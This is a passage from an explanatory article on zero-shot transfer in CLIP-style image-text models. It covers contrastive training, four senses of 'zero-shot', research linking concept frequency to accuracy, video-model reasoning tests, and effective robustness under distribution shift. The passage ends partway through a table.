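# Zero-shot generalisation and understanding in models trained on images and text from the web

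## How models learn from captioned images

Zero-shot transfer is the ability of a machine-learning model to perform a task without training on examples from that task's own dataset. In computer vision, the term is mostly used for models trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web. Given a photograph and a list of category names, such a model picks a name, even though it was not trained on that list. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021. Researchers disagree about where the ability comes from, how far it reaches and whether it involves any understanding of the things named.

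### Captions in place of labels

Before CLIP, researchers usually trained image classifiers on a fixed list of labels. The standard list came from ImageNet, a dataset of 1.28 million training photographs that human annotators had sorted into 1,000 classes. A network trained on ImageNet has one output per class, and training raises the output for the right class relative to the others. The network never uses the class names, so swapping two of them in the accompanying file would not change it. Adding a class requires new labelled photographs and more training. The list also has odd gaps, such as the lack of a general "person" class. Researchers who score an ImageNet model on pictures of people have therefore had to pool its outputs for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver.

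*Natural-language supervision* means training a vision model on the text that accompanies images instead of on a fixed list of labels. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trace the idea to a 1999 attempt to predict the nouns and adjectives in documents that came with pictures. Their model, CLIP, differed mostly in scale, since the closest earlier models had trained on only one or two hundred thousand images. Such text takes little work to collect because people write it anyway, and it covers actions and places as well as objects, but it is messy. In one public collection of 100 million photographs, many of the "titles" were file names such as 20160716_113957.JPG, and about 15 million photographs remained once the researchers kept only those with an English title or description.

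### CLIP's training, step by step

Radford and colleagues therefore built their own set of 400 million image-text pairs from public sources on the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries. The query list started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. The researchers then added word pairs that occur together unusually often, the titles of much-searched Wikipedia articles, and entries from WordNet, a lexical database of English. They included at most 20,000 pairs per query, which kept very common words from dominating the dataset. This limit did not add examples of rare words, though. The average was about 800 pairs per query, far below the limit, so a great many queries must have found few pairs. OpenAI has not released the dataset, so outsiders cannot check what is in it.

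CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a text into a list of the same length (between 512 and 1,024 numbers in the models that OpenAI released). Each list is an *embedding*, a vector that represents the image or text. CLIP compares two embeddings only by their direction, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

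Both networks start from random values. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of N image-text pairs. For CLIP, N was 32,768.
2. Run the N images through the image encoder and the N texts through the text encoder.
3. Compute the cosine of every image embedding with every text embedding. This fills an N×N table in which the true pairs lie on the diagonal. With N at 32,768 the table has just over a billion cells, and only 32,768 of them are true pairs.
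4. Adjust both encoders so that the cosines on the diagonal rise and the others fall.

The quantity that the last step reduces is a symmetric cross-entropy loss. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine between image $i$ and text $j$, and $\alpha$ for a positive number that multiplies all the cosines. Then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\alpha s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\alpha s_{ji}}}\right]$$

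The left-hand fraction is the probability the model gives to the correct text for image $i$, out of all the texts in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability it gives to the correct image for text $i$, out of all the images. The loss is called symmetric because it includes both. It would be zero if both probabilities were 1 for every pair. Giving every option equal probability produces a loss of log 32,768, or about 10.4.

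The multiplier $\alpha$, whose reciprocal is called the temperature, controls how sharply the probabilities react to small differences between cosines. Training adjusts it along with the model's other parameters. It began at about 14, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because training became unstable without a cap.

A model that learns by this kind of comparison is called a *contrastive image-text model*. The loss only requires the text embedding to separate the true caption from the 32,767 others that happen to be in the same batch, so the embedding need not capture everything in the caption. If only one picture in the batch shows a horse, the word "horse" is nearly enough to identify the right caption, and who is riding the horse hardly affects the loss.

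The researchers had first tried a network that predicted the caption word by word. It learned to recognise ImageNet's classes three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted which words occur in the caption, regardless of order. Replacing prediction with matching made learning another four times more efficient, so the researchers chose a contrastive loss to save computation. Even so, the largest of CLIP's vision transformers (a type of network that cuts the image into patches) took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors, and each model went through the full dataset 32 times.

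### From captions to a classifier

This training doesn't involve sorting images into classes. To use CLIP as a classifier, a user writes one caption for each class and uses the model to find the caption that best matches the image. Radford and colleagues used the template "A photo of a {label}." by default. A bare class name can be ambiguous. ImageNet has separate classes for construction cranes and the birds called cranes, and "boxer" in a dataset of pets is a dog. For such cases they added a hint, as in "A photo of a {label}, a type of pet."

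Suppose the embedding of a dog photograph has cosines of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 with the embeddings of three captions. CLIP multiplies each cosine $s_k$ by $\alpha$, here 100, and turns the results into probabilities with the formula used in training, $p_k = e^{\alpha s_k} / \sum_m e^{\alpha s_m}$.

| Caption | Cosine | Cosine × 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a dog. | 0.30 | 30 | about 99.3% |
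| A photo of a wolf. | 0.25 | 25 | about 0.7% |
| A photo of a cat. | 0.20 | 20 | under 0.01% |

The 99.3% is easy to overinterpret. The cosines are close together, and the probability is this high mainly because the multiplier is large. With $\alpha$ at its starting value of 14, the same three cosines would give roughly 58%, 28% and 14%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the cosines, so cosines of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.00 would produce exactly the probabilities in the table. They also always add up to 100% over the captions supplied, so even a photograph of a teapot would get probabilities for dog, wolf and cat that total 100%.

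The three text embeddings play the same mathematical role as the last layer of an ImageNet network, which also has one vector per class. An ImageNet network learns those vectors from labelled photographs, whereas CLIP computes them from text, so adding a class requires only one new sentence. The wording of that sentence has some effect on accuracy. On ImageNet, using the default template instead of bare class names raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the text embeddings of 80 templates added another 3.5.

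### Probes and distributions

Researchers can also fit that last layer to labelled images while leaving the encoder unchanged. A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on a model's embeddings to find out what information they hold. Radford and colleagues preferred probes to retraining the whole network, because retraining can repair a poor representation and so hide that it was poor. A linear probe has the same form as CLIP's caption-based classifier, so where the probe does much better, the embedding holds information about the classes that the caption-based classifier did not use. A high probe score does not show whether the model uses that information in its ordinary operation.

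The meaning of any such score depends on how the test images relate to the training images. The *training distribution* is how likely different kinds of images and texts are to appear in the training data, and the *test distribution* is the same for the test data. For an ImageNet model scored on ImageNet's own test photographs, the two are nearly identical because the same collection process produced both. But CLIP trained on captioned web images and may be tested on house numbers from Google Street View. The text can differ too. One-word captions were rare in CLIP's training data, so a class name alone is slightly unusual input, which is one reason to use a full sentence.

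### Models that answer in text

CLIP scores how well an image matches a text that someone supplies, but it does not write text itself. A *generative multimodal model* is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. Language models represent each token (a word or piece of a word) in a sequence as a vector and predict the next token. To add an image, the builders convert it into vectors that can go in the same sequence.

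*MS-Resampler* (2026) outlines the common design, which uses an image encoder and a projector. The encoder cuts the image into patches and produces a vector for each patch instead of one for the whole image. A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 14-by-14-pixel patches gives 256 vectors. The projector, typically a small network, maps each vector into the space the language model uses for its tokens. The language model then processes the image vectors together with the user's question and generates an answer.

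Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used a common recipe for joining an image encoder to a language model. They first trained only the projector, on about 558,000 examples. Then they trained the projector and the language model together on about 665,000 more. They did this for all 210 combinations of 70 image encoders and three small language models, and tested each on 11 benchmarks.

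Yang and colleagues ranked encoders by how well a linear probe could classify images from their embeddings, and this ranking agreed only moderately with the ranking of the finished models. The rank correlation was between 0.48 and 0.59, depending on the language model, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation rose to between 0.82 and 0.90 when they used a measure of how closely the similarities between images in the encoder match the similarities between captions in the language model, so the finished model's performance depends in good part on how well the two components fit together.

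They also give two anecdotes from a model whose image vectors can be turned back into a picture by a separate decoder. The model correctly named the author on one book cover even though the lettering in the reconstructed picture was unreadable, though the language model's knowledge of books may have helped. On another cover, the reconstruction showed the title plainly, but the model answered wrongly. The encoder's output can contain information that the language model doesn't use, and the language model also has knowledge that didn't come from images.

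A more controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) gave contrastive encoders with different amounts of prior training the same further training with a language model. More prior training raised the encoders' probe accuracy on ImageNet from 80.4% to 84.4%, but it did not improve the finished model's answers to questions about images, which were best with the least-trained contrastive encoder. An encoder that started from random values and was trained only with the language model did equally well.

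### Image encoders in current systems

Most current multimodal models still start from a pretrained image encoder, according to Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* The encoder is often a descendant of CLIP. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes models built on SigLIP 2, an encoder that processed about 40 billion image-text samples in training, and *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes an encoder trained contrastively on about 300 million pairs. Other developers have moved away from pretrained encoders. Kimi K3's encoder was trained from scratch together with the language model, as Brown and colleagues note. The model card for *Kimi K3* lists 401 million parameters for the encoder and 2.8 trillion for the whole model.

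Some models have no image encoder and feed patches of raw pixels almost directly into the language model. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, with 12 billion parameters, in a family that otherwise uses encoders. Google's *Gemma 4 12B the developer guide* lists those encoders as having 150 million or 550 million parameters, depending on the size of the model. Without an encoder, the language model has to learn to process images itself, which it does slowly at first. Training rewards only correct text, so the image patches have no influence until the text positions draw on them. Chen and colleagues found that the loss of such models fell slowly and then dropped suddenly. During the drop, the share of one middle layer's attention that went to the image rose from 0.22 to 0.65.

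Researchers have not settled whether leaving out the encoder hurts performance in the long run. Chen and colleagues extrapolate that models without one catch up after around $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations of training, a small amount by current standards. Brown and colleagues trained with up to nearly three times as many operations and found that these models were still behind on questions about images, though the architecture and data were different. In their experiments, reserving a set of parameters for images helped, and training those parameters beforehand made little difference.

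A weakness found in CLIP may or may not reappear in a system that answers in text, so researchers have to test each case.

Generalisation and understanding are also separate things to test. Testing generalisation means measuring which images and categories the model still labels accurately as the test moves away from the training data. Whether the model understands what it names is harder to establish, because accuracy alone does not show how it arrived at its answers. A model that matches photographs of cows to "A photo of a cow." may have learned to recognise the shape of the animal or the pasture behind it, and its score on ordinary photographs of cows would be the same in either case.

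## What "zero-shot" means

Zero-shot transfer only rules out training on examples from the test's own dataset. The term is easy to misread, because a model tested on recognising zebras can meet that condition even after seeing a million pictures of them in training. Researchers use "zero-shot" in at least four senses, which differ in what the model is supposed not to have seen before.

### Four things a model may not have seen

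In computer vision, the older sense of "zero-shot" is recognising *unseen categories*. Radford and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Lampert and colleagues for this sense. A classifier trains on labelled photographs of some kinds of object, then has to recognise other kinds for which it had none. It needs some other information about the new kinds, such as a list of their features.

Radford and colleagues used the term more broadly, for an *unseen dataset*. They treated this as a proxy for a third sense, the *unseen task*, which they took from a 2008 paper by Larochelle and colleagues, but they admit that the proxy is imperfect. The Street View photographs of house numbers test a recognisable task, but it is much less clear what real task is tested by CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten classes. In their view, zero-shot transfer on datasets like CIFAR-10 mostly measures robustness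 to a change in the images.

The strictest sense of "zero-shot" involves an *unseen concept*, one that no image or caption in the training data shows or names. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) applies this standard to CLIP. It is stricter than the unseen category, because a model trained without labelled zebras can still have seen many of them in the background of giraffe photos.

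Three zebra tests show how the senses come apart.

| Model and test | Category | Dataset | Task | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A CLIP-style model, trained on web pages with many captioned zebras, picks out zebras in wildlife-camera photographs | seen | unseen | seen | seen |
| A classifier trained on labelled horses and tigers learns from a description that a zebra is a striped horse, then sorts zebra photographs from the same collection | unseen | seen | seen | unseen, if no zebra appears anywhere in the training images |
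| The CLIP-style model has to say how many zebras a wildlife-camera photograph contains | seen | unseen | largely unseen | seen |

The first row is the usual situation for CLIP, where only the dataset is unseen. Nobody gave the model a class called "zebra", but captions containing the word work much like labels. The task isn't new either. Radford and colleagues describe every training step as a small made-up classification test, in which each caption in the batch is a class with one example.

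### CLIP's results in 2021

CLIP's zero-shot results, in that sense, were striking at the time. It reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 11.5% for Visual N-Grams, a 2017 system. Radford and colleagues knew of no other earlier system that had been tested this way. CLIP also matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs.

The comparison with Visual N-Grams mostly reflects four years' progress in hardware and networks. CLIP had ten times the data, used nearly 100 times the computation per prediction and probably used over 1,000 times the computation in training. Radford and colleagues acknowledge this. They also trained a small CLIP model on the same data as Visual N-Grams, and it matched the older system within a day on one graphics processor.

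In a broader test, CLIP beat a linear classifier on 16 of 27 datasets. The classifier was fitted to ResNet-50's features using each dataset's labelled training images, while CLIP had no such training. CLIP won by more than 20 percentage points on car models and dishes of food, but lost by more than 10 on flower species and aircraft variants. It also won by 14.5 points on a large set of human actions, perhaps because captions contain verbs and ImageNet's labels are nearly all nouns.

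CLIP was weak at counting objects, classifying satellite images, recognising German traffic signs and detecting tumours in lymph-node tissue. Its estimates of the distance to the nearest car could be close to random. Radford and colleagues point out that untrained people can count and read traffic signs, so those failures are informative. They doubt that the tumour test is fair, since almost no human could do it without examples either.

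The CLIP paper also estimates how many labelled examples per class a linear classifier on CLIP's own features needs to match the caption-based classifier. The median across datasets was 5.4, so a written class name typically worked about as well as five labelled images. The number ranged from less than one to 184, and was 16 on ImageNet.

Even in the sense of testing on unseen datasets, "zero-shot" describes CLIP a little loosely, because the researchers repeatedly checked its performance on full validation sets, often with thousands of labelled examples, while developing it. CLIP never trained on these sets, but the results guided the researchers' choices.

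### People and pet breeds

Radford and colleagues also gave one of the tests to five people, who looked at 3,669 photographs of cats and dogs and chose among 37 breeds or answered "I don't know". They could not search the internet. They averaged 53.7% with no example photographs and 75.7% with one example of each breed. A second example did not change the average. CLIP scored 93.5% without any example photographs.

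"No examples" means very different things for the participants and for CLIP, though. Nobody showed the participants a labelled Birman during the experiment, and some of them had presumably never connected the word with a cat. CLIP very likely saw captioned Birmans in training, because it went through 12.8 billion images, counting repeats, and the search queries used to collect them included many breed names from WordNet. The 40-point lead therefore reflects prior exposure as much as ability.

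People's accuracy rose by 22 points after they saw a single photograph of each breed. Nearly all of the gain came on images they had been unsure about. On the images they chose to answer, accuracy rose only from 69.7% to 78.5%. The participants could tell what they didn't know and use one picture to learn it. CLIP has no comparable way to use one picture. A linear classifier fitted to its features needs about four examples per class, on average over 20 datasets, to match the accuracy CLIP gets from the class names alone.

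### Counting concepts in the training data

If exposure matters this much, one would like to measure it. Since CLIP's own dataset is not public, Udandarao and colleagues worked with public datasets and with models that other groups had trained on them. They drew up a list of 4,029 concepts from 27 tests: class names from 17 classification datasets, and nouns from the captions or prompts of two image-retrieval and eight image-generation datasets. The list includes activities such as brushing teeth and scenes such as an abbey. They then counted each concept in three steps:

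1. Search the captions. A program reduced words to their dictionary form and recorded which captions contain each one. For a concept of several words, it kept the captions that contain all of them.
2. Search the images. A tagging model called RAM++ checked each image for each concept, with the help of short descriptions written by GPT-4.
3. Keep only the pairs in which the caption and the image both match.

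The third step matters because captions often have little to do with their pictures. In 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the dataset, the image and caption shared no listed concept, and manual checks of 200 pairs per dataset gave similar rates. The counts are still rough, because a caption about a pink dress and a primrose would pass the text search for "pink primrose", and because the researchers set the image tagger to avoid false matches even though this meant missing true ones.

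The study covers ten CLIP models, trained on datasets of 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs, and 24 models that generate images from text. For each CLIP model, the researchers grouped concepts by frequency and found that average accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of frequency. This trend held for all three prompt styles, and whether the researchers counted captions, images or matching pairs. The trend was less clear for the image generators, and human ratings from an earlier benchmark did not follow it consistently.

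Their figures for four models with the same image encoder, a mid-sized vision transformer, show the pattern. The figures are average accuracies in per cent, grouped by the number of matching pairs. The number in each dataset's name is its approximate size in millions of pairs.

| Training set | 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
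| CC-12M | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| YFCC-15M | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| LAION-400M | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |

### What "exponential data" means

The relation is *log-linear*. If $f$ is the number of matching pairs for a concept and $A$ the accuracy on it,

$$A \approx a + b\log_{10} f,$$

where $b$ is the number of percentage points that go with a tenfold increase in $f$. In the LAION-400M row, accuracy rises by 18.6 points over three tenfold steps, so $b$ is about 6. Suppose, in round numbers, that such a model scores 58% on concepts with 100 matching pairs.

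| Matching pairs | Accuracy on the line | Extra pairs for the last 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58% | |
| 1,000 | 64% | 900 |
| 10,000 | 70% | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 76% | 90,000 |

Each equal gain in accuracy therefore requires more data than the last. A gain of $g$ points requires $10^{g/b}$ times as many pairs, which is the exponential in the paper's title. Doubling the pairs for a concept would add less than two points. The line can't continue indefinitely, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

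The calculation uses a comparison between concepts as a forecast for a single concept, which the data don't quite support. Rare concepts differ from common ones in ways other than frequency. Many are bird species or aircraft variants, which are hard to tell apart however many examples there are.

The slogan "no zero-shot" leaves out the fact that a concept's own count only partly determines accuracy. In the table of measured accuracies, models with the same kind of encoder get 52.1% on concepts with fewer than ten matching pairs in LAION-400M, but 39.2% on concepts with thousands of pairs in CC-3M. A model evidently learns much about a rare bird from pictures of other birds. Accuracy also rises less steeply with a concept's count for LAION-400M than for the three smaller datasets.

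The zero column is harder to interpret. The main plots leave out concepts with no matching pairs, and the appendix reports that the trend holds when they are included. But the LAION-400M model's accuracy on these concepts is practically the same as in the next column, and a larger model trained on the same data does slightly better on them (60.4% against 58.9%). Either the model recognises things that it never saw together with their names, which would be zero-shot in the strict sense, or the tagger missed examples that were in the data. Udandarao and colleagues reasonably doubt their counts at this end of the scale, but the table is consistent with both explanations.

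### Controls, rare concepts and later tests

Near-copies of test images in the training data are unlikely to explain why models do better on common concepts. Udandarao and colleagues looked at a model trained on a set of 200 million images from which its builders had removed the 50 million most similar to test images. Accuracy fell substantially, but the log-linear trend remained. The trend also appeared in a model trained on 30 million computer-generated pairs, where the mix of concepts was deliberately different from the web's. These controls don't rule out that rare concepts are intrinsically harder.

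The researchers then built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. It has 130,000 images from after January 2023, a cutoff chosen to reduce overlap with training data. Half of the concepts had fewer than about 100 matching pairs in LAION-400M. The researchers meant to exclude concepts with no matching pairs, but the published statistics still list three. All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on this test than on ImageNet, even though ImageNet has more than three times as many classes to choose between. The accuracy of OpenAI's largest model fell from 75.5% on ImageNet to 45.3% on the new test. The best model's accuracy fell only from 83.4% to 71.9%, and in general the gap narrowed as models improved. This suggests that performance on rare concepts has no fixed ceiling, though the stronger models may have had more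 examples of them.

In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP's accuracy on an ImageNet class depends less on how common the class is than an ordinary supervised classifier's does, and less still as the training data grow. They attribute this partly to the number of classes compared at each training step. A supervised classifier compares all 1,000 classes every time, so common classes keep lowering the scores of rare ones. CLIP compares only the captions in its batch, and in one of their datasets a batch of 1,024 pairs covered about 600 classes. When they made a supervised classifier choose among a random subset of classes at each step, its bias towards common classes shrank to roughly the level of a CLIP model trained on simple template captions. More descriptive captions reduced CLIP's bias further.

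This is compatible with Udandarao and colleagues' finding. Wen and colleagues correlated the frequency and accuracy of individual classes, whereas the straight lines come from averages over groups of concepts, which hide the scatter within each group. Frequency can therefore predict average accuracy well even if it predicts the accuracy of a particular class badly. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) shows some of that scatter. It puts ImageNet's classes in 25 groups of 40, and several points still stray from the line, with some common classes doing poorly. Udandarao and colleagues had noticed similar dips, which they attributed to ambiguous words such as "watch" and "bear" and broad ones such as "dog".

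The 2026 study also comes closer to an experiment on frequency, because its method shows the model rare concepts more often during training. The model beat a baseline on those concepts after seeing half as many samples, with almost no loss on common ones. So more exposure does seem to improve accuracy, and developers can shift exposure towards rare concepts without collecting more data. How often individual objects appear in the pretraining data also predicts how well CLIP handles pairs of them, according to *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025).

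### Unseen tasks and video models

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) extended the term, in its unseen-task sense, to video generation in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. They tested Veo 3, a Google model that generates a short video from a starting image and a text. They count a result as zero-shot if the model does the task by following a written instruction, without further training or an added component for that task. In one test, they gave Veo a picture of a maze and an instruction to slide a red circle along the white path to a green circle.

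The researchers generated 18,384 videos, each eight seconds long. They tried 62 tasks 12 times each and judged the outcomes themselves, and they measured seven tasks more systematically. Some of the measured results:

| Task | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing edges (score out of 1) | 0.77 | 0.90 for the best specialised model |
| Separating objects (overlap out of 1) | 0.74 | 0.73 for Nano Banana, Google's image editor |
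| Lining up all the animals in a picture | up to 93% | about chance for the earlier Veo 2 |
| Solving 5×5 mazes | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |
| Completing analogies with a reflection or rotation | below chance (33%) | below chance for Veo 2 |

All rows but the last show the best of ten attempts, which makes the model look more useful than it is, since a user who doesn't know the answer can't always tell which attempt is best. If the attempts were independent and the mazes equally hard, a success rate of 14% per attempt would be enough to solve 78% of mazes within ten attempts, because $1-(1-0.14)^{10}\approx 0.78$. The real rate per attempt may well be higher. The wording of the prompt also mattered. On a task of completing symmetrical patterns, the best and worst prompts differed by 40 points for recognisable shapes and by 64 for random patterns. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that their scores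 are a lower bound on what the model can do. This is fair as far as prompts go, but taking the best of ten attempts raises the scores.

Wiedemer and colleagues claim that nobody *explicitly trained* Veo for the tasks. Apart from removing noise, none was a training objective. Their claim does not cover how often similar examples appear in the training videos. People post recordings of mazes being solved, and Veo separated objects better against a green background than a white one (0.74 against 0.66), which the researchers suggest may be because green screens are common in video. Later papers have sometimes overstated the claim. *Beyond the Last Frame* (2025) reports it as generalisation to tasks that the models "have not encountered during training", which one could verify only by searching the training data.

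It is also unclear which component of Veo solved some of the tasks. The public version passes every prompt through a language model that rewrites it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably produced the solutions to some tasks, such as Sudoku. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry patterns or a robot-navigation task from the image alone, which supports the claim that the video model solved those three itself.

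Follow-up tests have mostly been less favourable. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, gave Veo 3 problems in 12 categories, from geometry to medical images, and generated six videos for each. It did well with large, distinct objects and short, simple paths, but failed with tiny objects and long routes with many branches. They judged it "not yet reliable" as a reasoner on its own. *ViGoR-Bench* (2026) scores a video's visual quality separately from whether it reaches the right result. Kling 1.6 scored 77.0% for visual quality and 1.6% for correct results. A viewer could easily mistake good visual quality for a correct result. Kling 1.6 was released in 2024 and Veo 3 in 2025, and newer models may do better.

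The mechanism is also disputed. Wiedemer and colleagues suggested that a video model works through a problem frame by frame, much as a language model can write out intermediate steps, and they called this *chain-of-frames*. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) finds instead that the solution forms mainly over the successive rounds in which the model turns noise into a video. These tasks may also not remain zero-shot for long. *VGI-Bench* (2026) notes that one group has already used a large collection of reasoning tasks for fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on mazes may still solve new ones, but maze-solving is no longer an unseen task for it.

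### What is left of the term

Even if a concept was in the training data, "zero-shot" classification is convenient because the user needs no labelled pictures. The test photographs are also new, so the model has to generalise from the zebras in its training data to, for example, zebras photographed by a wildlife camera. The camera, lighting and background often differ between the two.

However, a score of 76.2% on ImageNet does not show that CLIP can recognise concepts absent from its training data. That would require checking that a concept is missing from both the images and the captions, which outsiders cannot do for CLIP's own dataset. The indirect evidence is mixed. CLIP did badly on handwritten digits, which its training data almost entirely lacked, but the models trained on LAION-400M did surprisingly well on concepts with a count of zero. For most of what CLIP and its successors can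 name, "zero-shot" is best understood as "without examples from the benchmark dataset".

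## Robustness under distribution shift, and whether language explains it

A *distribution shift* is a systematic difference between the data used to train or tune a model and the data used to test it, such as the difference between web photographs of zebras and pictures from a wildlife camera. When CLIP came out in 2021, it lost much less accuracy under several such shifts than ImageNet classifiers did. Later experiments mostly suggest that this advantage comes from the choice of training images rather than from language, which had seemed a likely explanation because learning from captions was CLIP's most conspicuous difference. One group argues that much of the advantage comes from how researchers measured it.

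### Natural and synthetic shifts

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate two kinds of shift. For a *synthetic shift*, researchers alter existing test images, for example by adding noise, blur or simulated fog, or by making tiny changes to the pixels that an algorithm has chosen to mislead the model. For a *natural shift*, they use unaltered images that somebody collected or produced differently. "Natural" therefore covers drawings as well as photographs. Most research on CLIP's robustness uses these four natural test sets, which share some or all of ImageNet's classes:

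- ImageNetV2 contains new photographs, which its creators collected by following ImageNet's original procedure closely.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches.
- ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes.
- ObjectNet contains photographs of objects against varied backgrounds, rotated and seen from varied viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.

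Most ImageNet models are about 12 percentage points less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. People do about equally well on both, so wrong labels or harder pictures are unlikely to explain the drop.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Techniques that made models more robust to synthetic shifts, such as artificial noise, usually did little or nothing to reduce the loss of accuracy under natural shifts, such as a new batch of ordinary photographs.

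### Effective and relative robustness

Accuracy on the shifted test is a poor measure of robustness, because models that do better on the standard test usually do better on the shifted one too. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% under a shift, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate under the shift but loses 14 points, while the first loses only five. The size of the drop is also a poor measure, because a model that guesses at random on both tests loses nothing.

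*Effective robustness* is accuracy under a shift beyond what a model's accuracy on the standard test set predicts. The prediction comes from ordinary models. Researchers plot each model's accuracy on the two tests, after applying the logit transformation to both numbers:

$$\operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

This stretches the ends of the scale, so that an improvement from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. On these stretched axes the ordinary models lie close to a straight line with slope $w$ and intercept $b$. For ImageNetV2 the fit is almost perfect ($r^2$ of 1.00), and for ObjectNet it is 0.95. Converting the line back into ordinary percentages gives the baseline $\beta$, and a model's effective robustness $\rho$ is its distance above that baseline:

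$$\beta(x)=\operatorname{logit}^{-1}\big(w\operatorname{logit}(x)+b\big),\qquad \rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

This invented example uses a line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1.5. A standard accuracy of 76% has a logit of 1.15. Subtracting 1.5 gives −0.35, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 41% under the shift. A model that scores 70% under the shift therefore has an effective robustness of 29 points. The other two rows use the same line.

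| Standard accuracy | Predicted under the shift | Measured under the shift | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 41% | 70% | 29 points |
| 90% | 67% | 70% | 3 points |
| 60% | 25% | 35% | 10 points |

The first two models do equally well on the shifted test, but the second is hardly better than its standard accuracy predicts. The third shows that a bad model can score well on effective robustness. Suppose a technique turned an ordinary model, with 76% on the standard test and 41% under the shift, into the third model. Effective robustness would rise from zero to 10 points, although the model would make more mistakes on both tests.

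For this reason Taori and colleagues also define *relative robustness*, the change in shifted accuracy that a technique produces. If $f'$ is the model after the technique and $f$ the model before it,

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f')-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f).$$

In the invented case it is −6 points. Real models show a similar pattern on a natural test that takes short runs of similar video frames and scores a model on the frame it handles worst. Models trained to withstand adversarial changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test, but the average relative robustness for ResNet-50 networks was −8.5 points. A useful technique has to improve both measures.

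In 2020, almost nothing improved effective robustness. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, and the gains were small. Several networks trained on a billion Instagram images reached an effective robustness of 1.5 points on shifts between datasets. Another network trained on 300 million images collected by Google scored −0.2, so a large dataset was evidently not enough by itself.

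### CLIP's smaller gap

CLIP's developers tested it on seven natural distribution shifts and found that the gap between its ImageNet accuracy and its accuracy under shift was up to 75% smaller than for ImageNet models. CLIP models lose about six points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, compared with 12 for most ImageNet models.

The same researchers then fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's embeddings, using ImageNet's labelled training photographs. This raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, which they estimated was equivalent to about three years of progress in the field. But average accuracy under distribution shift fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, whose photographs most resemble ImageNet's, and fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch.

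Only the last layer had changed, while the image encoder and its embeddings stayed the same. CLIP's effective robustness therefore depends partly on how the embeddings are turned into a classifier. A classifier fitted to ImageNet can learn regularities that help with ImageNet's photographs but fail elsewhere, though CLIP's developers said they did not know whether this explained the result.

They were also cautious about what caused the original advantage. CLIP differed from ImageNet models in the size and variety of its data, in its use of language, and in not having been trained on ImageNet, so comparing the finished models could not separate the effects of these factors.

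### Ruling out causes one at a time

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, listed five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness and looked for a comparison that would isolate each. CLIP's developers had already found that the network's architecture and size did not affect this robustness.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Change in effective robustness |
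|---|---|---|
| Size of the training set | Random subsets of one dataset, in earlier studies | None |
| Captions during training | Captions or class labels for the same photographs | None on most shifts |
| Wording of the prompts | Over 100 experiments with templates and class names | None beyond the effect of lower accuracy |
| Contrastive loss | Image-only contrastive methods on ImageNet | Little or none |
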